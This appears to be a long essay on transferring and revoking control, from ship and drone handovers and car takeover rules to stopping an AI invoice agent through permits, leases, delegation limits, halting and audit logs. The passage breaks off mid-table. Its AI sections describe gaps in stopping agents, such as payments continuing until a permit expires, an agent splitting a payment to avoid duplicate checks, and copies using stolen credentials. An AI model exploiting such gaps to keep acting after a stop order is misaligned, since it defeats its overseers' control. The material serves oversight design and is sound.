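Pilots hand over an aircraft with a three-sentence exchange that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends. The pilot who is flying says "You have the flight controls" and keeps flying until the other pilot takes hold and answers "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats "You have the flight controls" and looks across to check.

The spoken exchange needs no equipment, and the repetition gives both pilots a chance to catch a misunderstanding. It covers the offer, acceptance and confirmation but only partly checks readiness, since a pilot can give the right answer while distracted by a chart. The wording also refers to all the flight controls together. On a ship where steering and engine power can be at different consoles, the crew would have to name each control.

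### The collision of USS John S. McCain

USS John S. McCain, a US Navy destroyer, entered the busy Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017 with one sailor, the helmsman, controlling both steering and thrust. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain noticed at 5:19 a.m. that the helmsman was struggling to do both. He ordered the crew to leave steering with the helmsman and move thrust control to a second console, the lee helm, where another sailor would operate it.

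The crew also moved the steering to the lee helm without realizing it. According to The Diplomat (2017), the helmsman had been holding the rudders 1 to 4 degrees to the right to counter a current. When control shifted, the rudders returned to the centre and the current began to push the ship left. The helmsman found that his controls had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

The official US report, the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019, MAR-19/01), found no fault in the steering machinery, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. Somebody at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering without any action by the helmsman. The ship was in backup manual mode, which permits such a transfer. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures,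 Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) explains that this mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers and that steering was available throughout.

The captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, but the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller because the crew had unintentionally unlinked the two throttles during the transfer. According to Professional Mariner, the left engine fell to 44 revolutions per minute while the right one stayed at 87, which made the ship turn left faster.

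Sailors at an emergency steering position in the stern then took control. Their console already indicated 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudders swung hard left. Control moved between the bridge and the stern several times. *The Navy Installed Touch-screen Steering Systems To Save Money*, a discussion among mariners that quotes the NTSB report, puts the steering back with the helmsman at 5:23:16 and in the stern again at 5:23:27. The helmsman had acknowledged the captain's order for 15 degrees of right rudder but lost control before he could carry it out. By 5:23:43 the stern crew had the rudders 15 degrees to the right, too late to avoid the tanker Alnic MC. The tanker's bow struck the sleeping quarters, and ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

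The captain's three orders were clear, but at every step the party in control, the effect or both were not.

| Step | Trigger | Party in control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain splits the controls | Clear for thrust; nobody ordered a transfer of steering | Unclear: the lee helm had the steering and the crew did not know | Unclear: steering moved with thrust |
| Helmsman reports lost steering | Unclear: the crew took a transfer for a breakdown | Unclear: the lee helm still had the steering | Unclear: the rudders had moved to the centre |
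| Captain orders 10 knots | Clear | Clear: the lee helm had thrust | Unclear: only one propeller slowed |
| Stern takes the steering | Unclear: the crew was responding to a breakdown that had not happened | Unclear: control kept moving between bridge and stern | Unclear: the rudders swung left |
| Captain orders right rudder | Clear | Unclear: the stern took over before the helmsman could act | Clear, but delayed |

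A large red button, the one control designed to settle who was steering, would have returned the steering to the helmsman's console. The NTSB found that pressing it when the helmsman first reported the problem would probably have avoided the collision. Nobody pressed it, and according to Professional Mariner, crew members mistakenly thought that it sent the steering to the stern.

### Training or a better transfer

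The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The written instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between consoles. The board also found that the touch-screen design made errors more likely and that the crew was acutely tired. Its seven recommendations include written procedures for transferring control, a test of each sailor's ability to do so, and the use of computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency.

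The Navy mainly emphasizes training. Its account of the collision attributes the crew's lack of preparation to insufficient training, weak command and poor watchkeeping. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. In *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, Naval Safety Command tells sailors to master their own console, memorize the emergency procedures and rehearse them often. Navy ships have more than 20 types of steering console, so a sailor skilled on one may not be skilled on another.

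The Naval Safety Command bulletin describes other handovers that went wrong without a collision. One new helmsman assumed the autopilot was steering when the ship was in manual. Nobody steered, and the ship drifted about 40 degrees off course towards a tug with a tow before the navigator noticed. On another ship, sailing close alongside a second vessel to transfer supplies, a mariner mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control in the stern without permission.

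A third ship left its pier with steering control still in the stern after tests the day before. When the bridge reported a failure, the sailor in the stern operated the switches to take control, but he already had it, so he gave it to the bridge instead. The crew needed up to 20 minutes to find the error, while tugs held the ship in place. A command that switches control between two places does the opposite of what the sailor intends whenever he is wrong about which place has it. A command that sets control to a named place ("steering to stern") would have avoided this error, because repeating it changes nothing.

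Better training would probably have helped in all of these cases, since a trained sailor checks who has control before acting. But training has to work on every watch, including when a tired sailor is on loan from another ship. Requiring an action at both consoles to transfer control protects the ship when training fails.

Requiring both actions every time would block a transfer when the helmsman's console is dead, because nobody can release control from it. The crew at the stern must be able to take over alone in that case, so a one-sided transfer should exist as a separate emergency procedure that sounds an alarm at both positions. The McCain's crew was using the mode without the safeguard during ordinary steering.

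### The Predator B near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a mismatch between two consoles caused a US Customs and Border Protection drone, a Predator B, to crash near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody on the ground was hurt. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency, presents the investigators' findings.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the aircraft from one while a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft's flight.

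| Lever position | At the console flying the aircraft | At the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. If the pilot transferred control to that console without moving the lever, that position changed from a harmless camera setting to a command to stop the engine.

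During the flight the pilot's console froze, and he switched to the other one. The checklist required him to match the levers first. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* reports that he told investigators he was in a "hurry" and did not. The procedures also called for a second person to help with the switch. A technician should have acted as copilot but did not, and the pilot's former instructor was in a building across the airfield (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007).

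The switch cut the fuel. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, because his main display no longer showed engine data and the console used the same tone for every fault. He could not tell whether the second console had frozen too, so he sent the aircraft onto its preset route for a lost connection. It kept descending without power until it was too low for its radio link to work. To save its battery, it had already shut down its satellite link and the transponder that let air traffic controllers track it. Investigators later found that the second console had been working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

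This handover had a clear trigger and a clear responsible party, since the same pilot was in charge before and after. The problem was its effect, which only a checklist item guarded against. The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use that checklist as part of the probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor from the control station. But the engine of a very similar aircraft flown by the US Coast Guard had shut down in the same way in July 2004, though its crew restarted it. Since two crews made the same mistake with the same lever, the lever's design deserves much of the blame.

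After the crash, designers proposed that the station refuse to transfer control while the lever positions did not match. The NTSB had not received enough detail to judge the change and asked the agency to ensure that accidental shutdowns could not occur. With this change, the station would enforce the checklist item instead of relying on the pilot to follow it. But it could also prevent a pilot whose first console had frozen from switching to another, so the station would need to show which lever was wrong and let him correct it in a second or two.

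Control engineers have another solution, called bumpless transfer, in which the new controller copies the current settings before it takes over. The machine then carries on as before until somebody gives a new order. This would have kept the fuel valve open at Nogales. On the McCain, sailors were supposed to do the same by hand, matching their console to the ordered rudder angle before taking control. Copying is unsafe only when the current setting is the problem, for example if a failing console has commanded full left rudder.

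### The transition demand in cars

A self-driving feature may hand control back to a driver who is watching a film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

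The system keeps driving after it issues a transition demand to the driver. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which stops the car in the safest place it can reach. The table shows a car that holds 130 km/h until that manoeuvre begins and then brakes at the normal maximum of 4 metres per second squared.

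| Time after the demand | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration; suspends entertainment on its built-in displays | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning and vibrates | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to stop, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| 19 seconds | Stands still | 524 m |

The ten seconds are a minimum, and a manufacturer may allow longer, but after a severe failure the car may begin stopping immediately. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. In the example, this means at least 524 metres before the exit.

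The driver cannot be relied on to avoid a sudden obstacle. At 130 km/h, the sensors must detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. The regulation therefore requires the system to stop for a stationary vehicle by itself. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes about 130 metres, which leaves little more than half a second before braking must begin.

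The system also checks whether the driver is ready before it needs to hand over control. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It also looks for signs of alertness such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, and must have detected at least two of these in the last 30 seconds to treat the driver as available. If it has not, it warns the driver, then issues a transition demand within 15 seconds.

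A driver who fell asleep just after passing the checks might get no warning for 30 seconds and no demand to take over for another 15. If the manoeuvre began ten seconds later and took nine seconds to stop the car, the car could travel for 64 seconds and more than two kilometres with nobody ready to drive. This is acceptable only if the software can handle everything that happens on the way.

The system never treats a lack of response as acceptance of control. When it demands a takeover, the driver can take control by holding the wheel while steering, braking or accelerating, or by pressing the off switch while in control of the steering. Holding the wheel is also enough if the system detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel does not switch the system off, so braking alone can't leave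 the car with nobody steering. The system also can't switch automatically to a mode that gives less help but continues to steer, so the driver does not have to guess how much help remains.

The confirmation is weaker. The car must signal that automated driving has ended, but it may do so by turning off the symbol that showed the system was active. It need not sound a new warning if the demand already included one. A driver concentrating on traffic could easily miss a symbol going out, although the hands-on-wheel requirement makes this less dangerous.

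If the car comes to a stop on its own, the system switches off and the car stays put until somebody drives it manually. The driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start. This keeps a previously unresponsive driver from resuming automated driving by pressing a button.

### How long drivers need

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator, from the takeover request to the driver's first action. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and after practice, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

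An average is a poor basis for a takeover time limit because the slowest drivers determine how often the limit is too short. In a 2017 study, Eriksson and Stanton told 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over driving when there was no emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds for those only watching the road and about 6 seconds for those reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds.

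Some of these people would have missed a ten-second limit. They were under no time pressure, so their slowest times probably overstate the delay after an insistent alarm. But volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen, while a commuter on the hundredth uneventful trip may not. If a fleet made 10,000 takeover demands a day and one response in a hundred took longer than the car allowed, 100 cars a day would stop in or beside fast traffic.

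A driver who responds quickly may also respond badly. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in 2013, drivers had either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse, checking their surroundings less and braking more. Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in a Leeds simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. Under Regulation 157, the test is whether the driver has hands on the wheel and shows signs of attention, but a driver can do both long before driving normally again.

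### Whether responsibility moves with the wheel

Suppose a driver takes the wheel at 130 km/h, two seconds before the car would hit a stationary lorry. The lorry is then 72 metres away, and a car braking hard on a dry road needs about 80 metres to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly. The driver would be in control at the moment of the crash but could hardly have prevented it by braking.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the nearest human can absorb the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. On this view, a handover at short notice transfers responsibility in name only. Leite Neves da Luz makes a similar complaint about ships' masters who lack the means to act, but the code for autonomous ships at least calls for time to become familiar with the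 ship before command passes.

The case for transferring responsibility at once is that the driver switched the system on, knew a demand to take over might come, and took the wheel deliberately. If the manufacturer remained responsible for the 40 seconds a driver may need to settle, it would have to answer for a driver who accelerated into another car during that time. A single moment of transfer is also easier for drivers, insurers and courts to apply.

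Regulation 157 makes the lorry case less likely, because the system must itself brake for the obstacle and may delay a takeover until the immediate danger has passed. But the regulation covers vehicle approval, and national law decides who is liable. Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, the user's protection could run out while the car was still bringing itself to a stop, so the user might be responsible for the software's driving.

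A fairer rule would depend on the cause of the crash. Drivers would be responsible for their own steering, braking and acceleration as soon as they took over. The company would remain responsible for a danger that was already developing at the handover, until the driver had had a realistic chance to see it and respond. This rule would be harder to apply than one that transfers responsibility at a fixed moment, and it would need better evidence than Regulation 157 guarantees. The car must record each takeover demand and each takeover, but the times need only be accurate to within a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. The required data do not include where the driver was looking, so a court might not know whether the driver had seen the lorry.

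## What changes when a transition takes effect

When a clerk stops the invoice agent, the control software changes a stored value from Limited to Suspended. This change does not by itself stop a payment. The program that sends payments may still hold a permission it received minutes earlier, the bank may be processing a payment it already has, and another agent may be doing work the invoice agent gave it.

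The transition table therefore has to specify which permissions end, what happens to actions in progress and to work delegated to other agents, and when the change is complete. The row for stopping the invoice agent covers sent and unsent payments, but not delegated work or when the stop is complete. Whether the agent stops paying depends on how it checks its permission.

### Revocation delay

A control server can give a payment program a *permit*, a signed message that allows payments for a fixed period. The program then checks only the permit. Designers often prefer this to having the program ask the server before every payment, because each request would take time and a server failure would halt all payments. A stop order prevents the server from issuing another permit, but the program can keep making payments until its current one expires.

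The agent pays ten invoices a minute. If its permit lasts five minutes and the server renewed it just before the stop order, up to 50 payments can follow the order. With a 30-second permit, up to five can. In general:

payments after the order ≤ payment rate × permit length

If the order arrives at a random moment, the average is half the maximum. Shorter permits reduce the average but make the agent depend more on the server. The table shows both effects, including what happens if the server fails for one minute during the batch.

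| Permit | Permits per batch | Most payments after a stop order | Effect of a one-minute server failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 2 | 50 | 20% chance of a pause, averaging 30 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 5 | Certain pause of 30 to 60 seconds |
| One payment | 100 | 1, if the program had just collected its permit | Certain pause of about a minute |

A one-minute pause costs the company almost nothing, while 50 unauthorized payments could cost a great deal, so it should choose short permits.

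The server can also send the stop order directly to the payment program. If the message takes two seconds, at most one payment follows. But messages get lost, and then only the permit's expiry limits the damage. A sensible design uses both, because the direct message shortens the usual delay and the expiry limits the longest one.

### How published designs end a permission

Some designs let an action finish once it has begun. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of robots that ask one another for help with tasks such as opening a secured door. When a person withdraws a robot's authority, the change takes effect at the next request and does not interrupt a task already running. This is reasonable for a robot holding a heavy load, which should not let go because a permission lapsed, but the delay lasts as long as the task. If the invoice agent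 treated its daily batch as one request, a stop order four minutes in would not prevent the other 60 payments from going out. Making each payment a separate request would let only the current one finish.

The robot design has a separate "override authority", which includes a level that lets a request pre-empt a robot's own schedule. An emergency stop would presumably have to use that level, because revocation alone is too slow.

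A *lease* ends at a fixed time whether or not anyone sends a message. *AWCP* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses leases to let one AI agent lend another a folder of files. The borrower may shorten the proposed lease or accept read-only access, and the lender then sends an exact end time. The lender can also cancel early, but none of the protocol's five message types is a cancellation, and the borrower's software lacks the "cancelled" and "expired" states that the lender's has. The borrower would have to learn of a cancellation from an error message or a lost connection.

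The lease table also has a gap that a completeness check would find. A lease can expire while the lender's software is in the "invited", "accepted" or "running" state, but not in "started", the state just after the lender has sent the access credentials. The lender can still cancel in that state, but this requires a person to act.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which uses both direct messages and credential expiry to withdraw authority. AULA registers each AI agent to a legally responsible person or organization, and a checkpoint called a "legal interlock" tests the agent's acts against contracts and other legal instruments. When someone revokes an agent's authority, the agent's home control server notifies every interlock that holds a credential derived from that authority. If another company's interlock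 misses the message, it still stops accepting the credential when the credential expires. The revocation can therefore be delayed by no more than the credential's validity period, which a partner company can know in advance.

That limit starts only when the revocation takes effect. AULA lets contracts set notice periods and periods for fixing a breach, which must end first. If a contract allowed seven days for every kind of breach, a dangerous agent could keep its authority for a week. Contracts with such periods need an exception for emergencies.

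*Faramesh* takes the strictest approach, which is to *fail closed* by blocking any action without a valid decision record. Each record covers one exact action under one version of the rules and one snapshot of the system's state, so a stop order that changes the rules or the state invalidates earlier records. In tests on a single workstation, *Faramesh* denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials involving a timeout or the kill switch, and blocked all 50,000 attempts to act under outdated rules. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent that pays one invoice every six seconds.

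*Faramesh* defines coverage as the share of attempts that either did not execute or had a valid record, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. By that definition, seven attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid record. The paper attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced, but a system that fails closed should have blocked those too.

The table applies the four designs to the invoice agent, assuming that a stop order reaches the control server at minute four but the server's messages to the agent fail.

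| Design | When permission ends | Payments that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | At the next request | 60, if the batch is one request |
| Nie and colleagues | At the end of the lease | 60, with a lease for the whole batch |
| Blycha and colleagues | When the credential expires | 50, with a five-minute credential |
| *Faramesh* | At the next check | 1, if it had already passed the check |

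### Actions under way

Revoking a permission prevents future actions, but it may not affect one that has already begun. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the action has progressed. The control software can hold a payment that has not left the company. Once the bank has the payment, only the bank can cancel it, and revoking the agent's login does not count as a request to cancel. After the money reaches the supplier, the company can ask for a refund, but it can't take back information, such as bank details emailed to the wrong person.

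The hardest case is an action with an unknown outcome. Suppose the agent submits an €800 payment and the clerk orders a stop before the bank replies. The stop prevents the agent from trying again, but nobody knows whether the supplier has the money. The invoice agent's table has no category for this payment. If the software counts the payment as unsent, the payment will become a draft when the agent resumes, and a clerk who releases the draft may pay the supplier twice. The stop row should therefore specify that such payments go on a separate list until the bank confirms what happened.

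The company also has to keep the €800 reserved in the meantime. If it released the amount, another payment could use it and the total could exceed the day's limit. But holding it indefinitely would block legitimate payments, so someone must be responsible for getting an answer. Banks and other services differ in whether they can cancel a request, recognize a duplicate or report an outcome, so the operational effect listed in the table has to match what the service can do.

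Recognizing duplicates makes a retry safer. *Faramesh* produced no double executions when its testers sent the same request a million times through 64 parallel workers. However, Zhou and Zhang warn that an AI agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan instead of repeating the request, for example by splitting a purchase or using a different tool. If the invoice agent replaced the €800 payment with two of €400, a check for identical requests would not detect the duplication.

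When a lease on borrowed files ends, what can be undone depends on how the files were shared. In the design by Nie and colleagues, a live connection applies the borrower's edits to the lender's files at once, so those edits remain after the connection closes. If the lender sends a compressed copy instead, the edits come back as snapshots. The lender can hold these for approval and reject unwanted edits, but can't make the borrower forget what it has read.

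An agent may also have acquired resources that give it new powers. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a refund that returns the money for a purchase but leaves the purchased credential working. If the invoice agent had bought access to a company register, suspending the agent and recovering the fee might leave the access key active.

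In Zhu and Wang's design, a broker holds such keys and gives the agent only a reference to them. Each use needs a single-use permit, which the broker checks again at the moment of the action. The permit is tied to numbered versions, called epochs, of the rules, identities and revocations in force. Raising the revocation number invalidates all earlier permits, so nobody has to find them. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a reference model accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The protection depends on every use going through the broker, so it would not help if the agent had kept its own copy of the key.

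### Work passed on to other agents

Suppose the invoice agent sends foreign payments to a currency agent, which uses a transfer agent to move the money. Stopping only the invoice agent could leave the other two running. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires each delegation to record its parent, scope and expiry, and to stay within the parent's authority. Without a record of the parent, nobody could tell which of the transfer agent's jobs came from the invoice agent.

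Delays in stopping can add up along a chain of agents. Say the invoice agent's five-minute permit starts at 9:00 and the clerk orders a stop a second later. At 9:04:59, the invoice agent can still give the currency agent a new five-minute permit. At 9:09:58, the currency agent can give one to the transfer agent, which can then move money until 9:14:58, almost 15 minutes after the stop order. To limit the delay to five minutes, every delegated permit must expire no later than the permit it came from.

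AULA invalidates every credential derived from a revoked one, so the agents further down the chain need no separate orders. Their interlocks still have to receive notice of the revocation or wait for the credentials to expire. An unregistered copy of the agent has no credential of its own, so companies that use AULA would refuse to deal with it, though a company outside the system might not check. If the copy carried a stolen copy of the old credential, companies that use AULA would accept it until the revocation arrived or the credential expired.

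Cancelling everything below a revoked agent can also stop unrelated work. The transfer agent may also work for the payroll department, and stopping the invoice agent should not delay salaries. Zhou and Zhang describe a design, VERA, that revokes individual links between agents and lets a shared agent continue while at least one independent authorization remains. This works only if each job is tied to a particular authorization. Otherwise the transfer agent could finish the invoice agent's payments under its payroll permission.

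Qin and colleagues limit chains of requests differently, by requiring approval for each one. If robot A may ask robot B for help, and B may ask C, A is not automatically allowed to ask C. This prevents authority from spreading unnoticed. However, revocation does not interrupt running tasks, so C would finish any job it had already started for B.

Under the common law of agency, a business that has presented someone as its agent can remain bound after the agent's authority ends, if a third party deals with the agent in good faith and does not know this. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879 in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he was still bound to a trader who had received no notice. They apply the same reasoning to AI agents. If the invoice agent had been agreeing payment dates with suppliers for a year, the company might have to honour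 a date the agent agreed a minute after its suspension.

AULA records separately when an agent's legal authority ends and when the agent is technically stopped, so a court could see whether a deal was made between the two. Contracts can allocate losses from that interval and treat the recorded revocation as notice to the other party. Treating it as notice protects the company that revoked the authority, but could put the loss on a supplier whose software had not yet received the message. For suppliers without such a contract, legislation would have to settle what counts as notice. AULA is a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among its open questions.

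### The HALT state

Software sometimes can't establish whether an action has permission. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, has it work out its authority from current facts before every action, because a permission granted earlier may no longer be justified. The check has three possible outcomes:

- EXECUTE: the software has all the facts it needs, and they permit the action.
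- DENY: it has all the facts, and they forbid the action.
- HALT: a fact is missing or too uncertain, or the facts violate a consistency rule.

In his example, a transfer depends on the account's status, a transaction limit and a risk indicator. The software must not rely on any fact with an uncertainty above 0.2. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1 and the other facts are in order, the transfer proceeds. If the amount exceeds the limit, the software denies it. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.35, the software halts.

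DENY and HALT resemble REJECT and HOLD in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, but a halt also starts a search for the missing fact. The software may also reduce the scope of the action or return to its last consistent state. If the fact arrives and supports the payment, the payment goes ahead without a new order. Unlike automatic release from Suspended, this is safe because no one has withdrawn the agent's permission.

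Halting makes the agent less available. Suppose the agent needs three facts, each from a separate service that works 99.5% of the time. If failures are independent, all three facts are available 98.5% of the time (0.995³), and the agent halts one or two payments in a batch of 100. If it needs ten such facts, availability falls to 95.1% and it halts about five. Real failures tend to last for a while, so the company would more likely see many days with no halts and then one on which the whole batch halted.

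Fernandez acknowledges these drawbacks, along with the time that repeated checks take and the danger of switching rapidly between halting and executing. He proves that the system eventually allows or denies a halted action if the missing facts become available and remain stable long enough to evaluate. If a fact never becomes available, the action can wait forever. His written procedure allows the software to escalate the problem, but the program he publishes only waits and tries again. A working system would need a deadline and a named person to take over.

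Fernandez argues that in safety-critical systems halting is always better than acting without established authority. This holds for a payment, but not for an aircraft in flight, which needs a fallback plan authorized in advance. His design is theoretical, and he leaves testing in real systems to future work.

### Checking that every part has changed

Several components may have to enforce a suspension. For the invoice agent, these *enforcement points* could be the payment program, the currency agent and the bank's list of permitted logins. If the payment program stops but the bank still accepts the agent's login, the system is in a *split state*. A *convergence check* reads the current state of every enforcement point before the control software declares the transition complete.

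Expiring permits also help when an enforcement point doesn't answer. If the bank accepts payments only with a valid 30-second permit, the company knows that the agent can't pay anyone once 30 seconds have passed since the server issued the last permit, even if the payment program never replies. With permanent passwords, a missing reply would leave the company unsure whether the agent could still pay.

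ZTGuard, the security software that Agbedo and Qu built to move network defences between Monitor, Alert and Enforce, checks whether a transition has taken effect. It changes the policy on two firewall management systems and then compares the state each one has reached with the intended state. If they don't match, it performs a *rollback*, a return to the last state it confirmed as valid. The rollback is also a transition, with its own target and a time limit of 60 seconds.

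A rollback to the last valid state is sensible after a failed promotion but would be dangerous after a failed suspension. If the payment program moves to Limited but the bank's new payment ceiling does not take effect, returning the agent to Advisory removes authority that the company can't yet control. If a suspension fails because one component did not stop, the last valid state is Limited, so a rollback would restart payments. The components that did stop should remain stopped while someone deals with the rest, for example by asking the bank to block the account.

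### A record that an outsider can follow

To find out whether anything happened after a stop order, an auditor needs to know when each part of the change took place. Here is a possible record for the invoice agent, assuming 30-second permits and a batch that began at 9:00.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:04:02 | Clerk orders a stop; server sets the state to Suspended and issues no more permits |
| 9:04:03 | Payment program confirms the stop: 39 payments confirmed, one without a reply, 60 unsent |
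| 9:04:32 | Currency agent has not answered; its last permit expires |
| 9:05:10 | Bank confirms the missing payment and reports none from the currency agent after the stop |
| 9:05:10 | Transition complete: 40 payments sent, 60 waiting |

The state changed at 9:04:02, the last permit expired 30 seconds later, and the company did not know the full effect until 9:05:10. If the log recorded only the state change, a reader could not see these delays. A full record would also include the actor, policy and evidence for each entry, as ZTGuard's log does.

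The auditor also has to be able to trust the record. *Faramesh* and ZTGuard link their entries in a chain. In *Faramesh*, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the entire log could still recalculate all the hashes, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. ZTGuard kept its chain only in the computer's memory during its evaluation, and the study did not establish whether the records would survive a crash.

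Logs of frequent actions can become too large to keep in full. Fernandez allows software to store only a sample of its detailed records, provided it logs every halt and every move between halting and executing.

### The ZTGuard experiment

Agbedo and Qu compared ZTGuard's state-machine procedure with one in which an operator makes the changes. They wrote 36 scenarios and ran each one under both procedures, with the same starting state, network data, AI recommendation and equipment faults. Fourteen scenarios involved ordinary transitions, ten a failed guard, eight a rollback and four a convergence problem. Twenty-two used records from two public collections of network attacks, and the other 14 used invented data for events missing from those collections, such as a failed login or a broken connection.

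The Control measure is the average of four scores between 0 and 1. Traceability measures whether the log shows the change of state. Accountability requires an actor and a pointer to evidence. Audit-chain completeness measures how many of the seven required fields are present. Reliable rollback requires any necessary return to an earlier state to finish within 60 seconds.

| Average score | Operator-driven | State machine | Difference |
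|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 0.472 | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Accountability | 0.694 | 0.972 | 0.278 |
| Audit-chain completeness | 0.797 | 0.972 | 0.175 |
| Reliable rollback | 0.917 | 0.972 | 0.056 |
| Control | 0.720 | 0.972 | 0.252 |

The state machine scored higher in 26 scenarios, the operator-driven procedure scored higher in one, and the two tied in nine. A standard paired test gave p < 0.001. Agbedo and Qu chose the scenarios deliberately instead of sampling them from real incidents, so the low p-value does not show that the advantage would be as large for an ordinary security team.

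About 94% of the improvement comes from the three scores for record-keeping. ZTGuard was built to keep these records, while the quality of the operator-driven records depended on scripts that imitated an operator. The experiment is good evidence that ZTGuard usually records what its designers intended, but much weaker evidence that it controls a network better.

The state machine did worse in only one scenario, S-024, but this was a serious failure that an average can hide. Someone without valid authentication tried to move the system from Alert to Enforce. ZTGuard correctly refused before anything changed but left no entry in the audit log, so an attacker could have tried repeatedly without leaving any trace there. Because the entry was missing, ZTGuard scored zero on all three record-keeping measures and 0.25 overall.

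The difference in rollback was small. Only four scenarios under each procedure produced a timed rollback, and any scenario that needed no rollback automatically scored 1. The state machine succeeded in three of the four and the operator-driven procedure in one, so the difference comes from two cases. The median recorded time was 21 seconds for the operator-driven procedure and 0.7 seconds for the state machine. At least three of the four operator-driven times must therefore have been under the 60-second limit, yet only one rollback succeeded, so some of the failures must have had a cause other than slowness. In scenario S-036, both procedures missed the limit, at 144 and 121 seconds, because the connection was badly delayed, and explicit rules can detect that a firewall has not responded but can't make it respond.

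The state machine also did better on convergence, by a similarly narrow margin. The operator-driven procedure left the two firewall systems in different states in two of the 36 scenarios, and the state machine did so in none.

Agbedo and Qu scripted all the operators (13 cautious, 12 hasty and 11 ordinary), so the experiment did not measure how real analysts make mistakes, consult each other or adapt. They also simulated the firewall management systems, and real ones may respond more slowly or fail in other ways.

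The scoring rules also differed between the procedures. For accountability, the state machine needed an actor and evidence in its last record, while any record was enough for the operator-driven procedure. For completeness, the state machine was scored on its last record and the operator-driven procedure on the average of all its records, so one poor early record could lower only the operator-driven score. Agbedo and Qu later reran the scenarios with two changes to the traceability rules, and no score changed. They did not make the other rules the same for both procedures, so the size of the overall difference remains uncertain.

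The AI recommendations were also artificial. In the scenarios based on attack data, the researchers assigned a confidence of 0.85 to 0.95 to records labelled as attacks and 0.15 to 0.45 to harmless ones, and set the threshold for action at 0.7. The recommendations in those scenarios were therefore always right, and the experiment did not test how either procedure handles wrong recommendations made with high confidence.

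## Changes of authority that nobody ordered or noticed

An autonomous system's authority state can change as a side effect of some other action, or change as its designers intended while the people in charge are paying attention to something else. It can also stay the same for months after the reasons for granting it have gone. People then rely on an authority state that the system is no longer in, or should no longer be in.

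### Losing track of the mode

Much of the research on this problem concerns airliners, whose autopilots have many modes. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argue that the more functions an automated system offers, the more its supervisor has to know, and the more attention it takes to track which mode is active and what the automation is doing.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, describes the typical mode error as taking an action that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. This happens when a person has lost track of the mode and the system responds to the same input differently in different modes. The crew of the USS John S. McCain lost track in this way when steering moved to another console.

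In 1997, Nancy Leveson and colleagues identified six design features that can lead to mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a later paper by Rodriguez, Zimmerman, Leveson and others, lists them. The table gives an invented example of each for the invoice agent.

| Design flaw | Example | What the clerk is missing |
|---|---|---|
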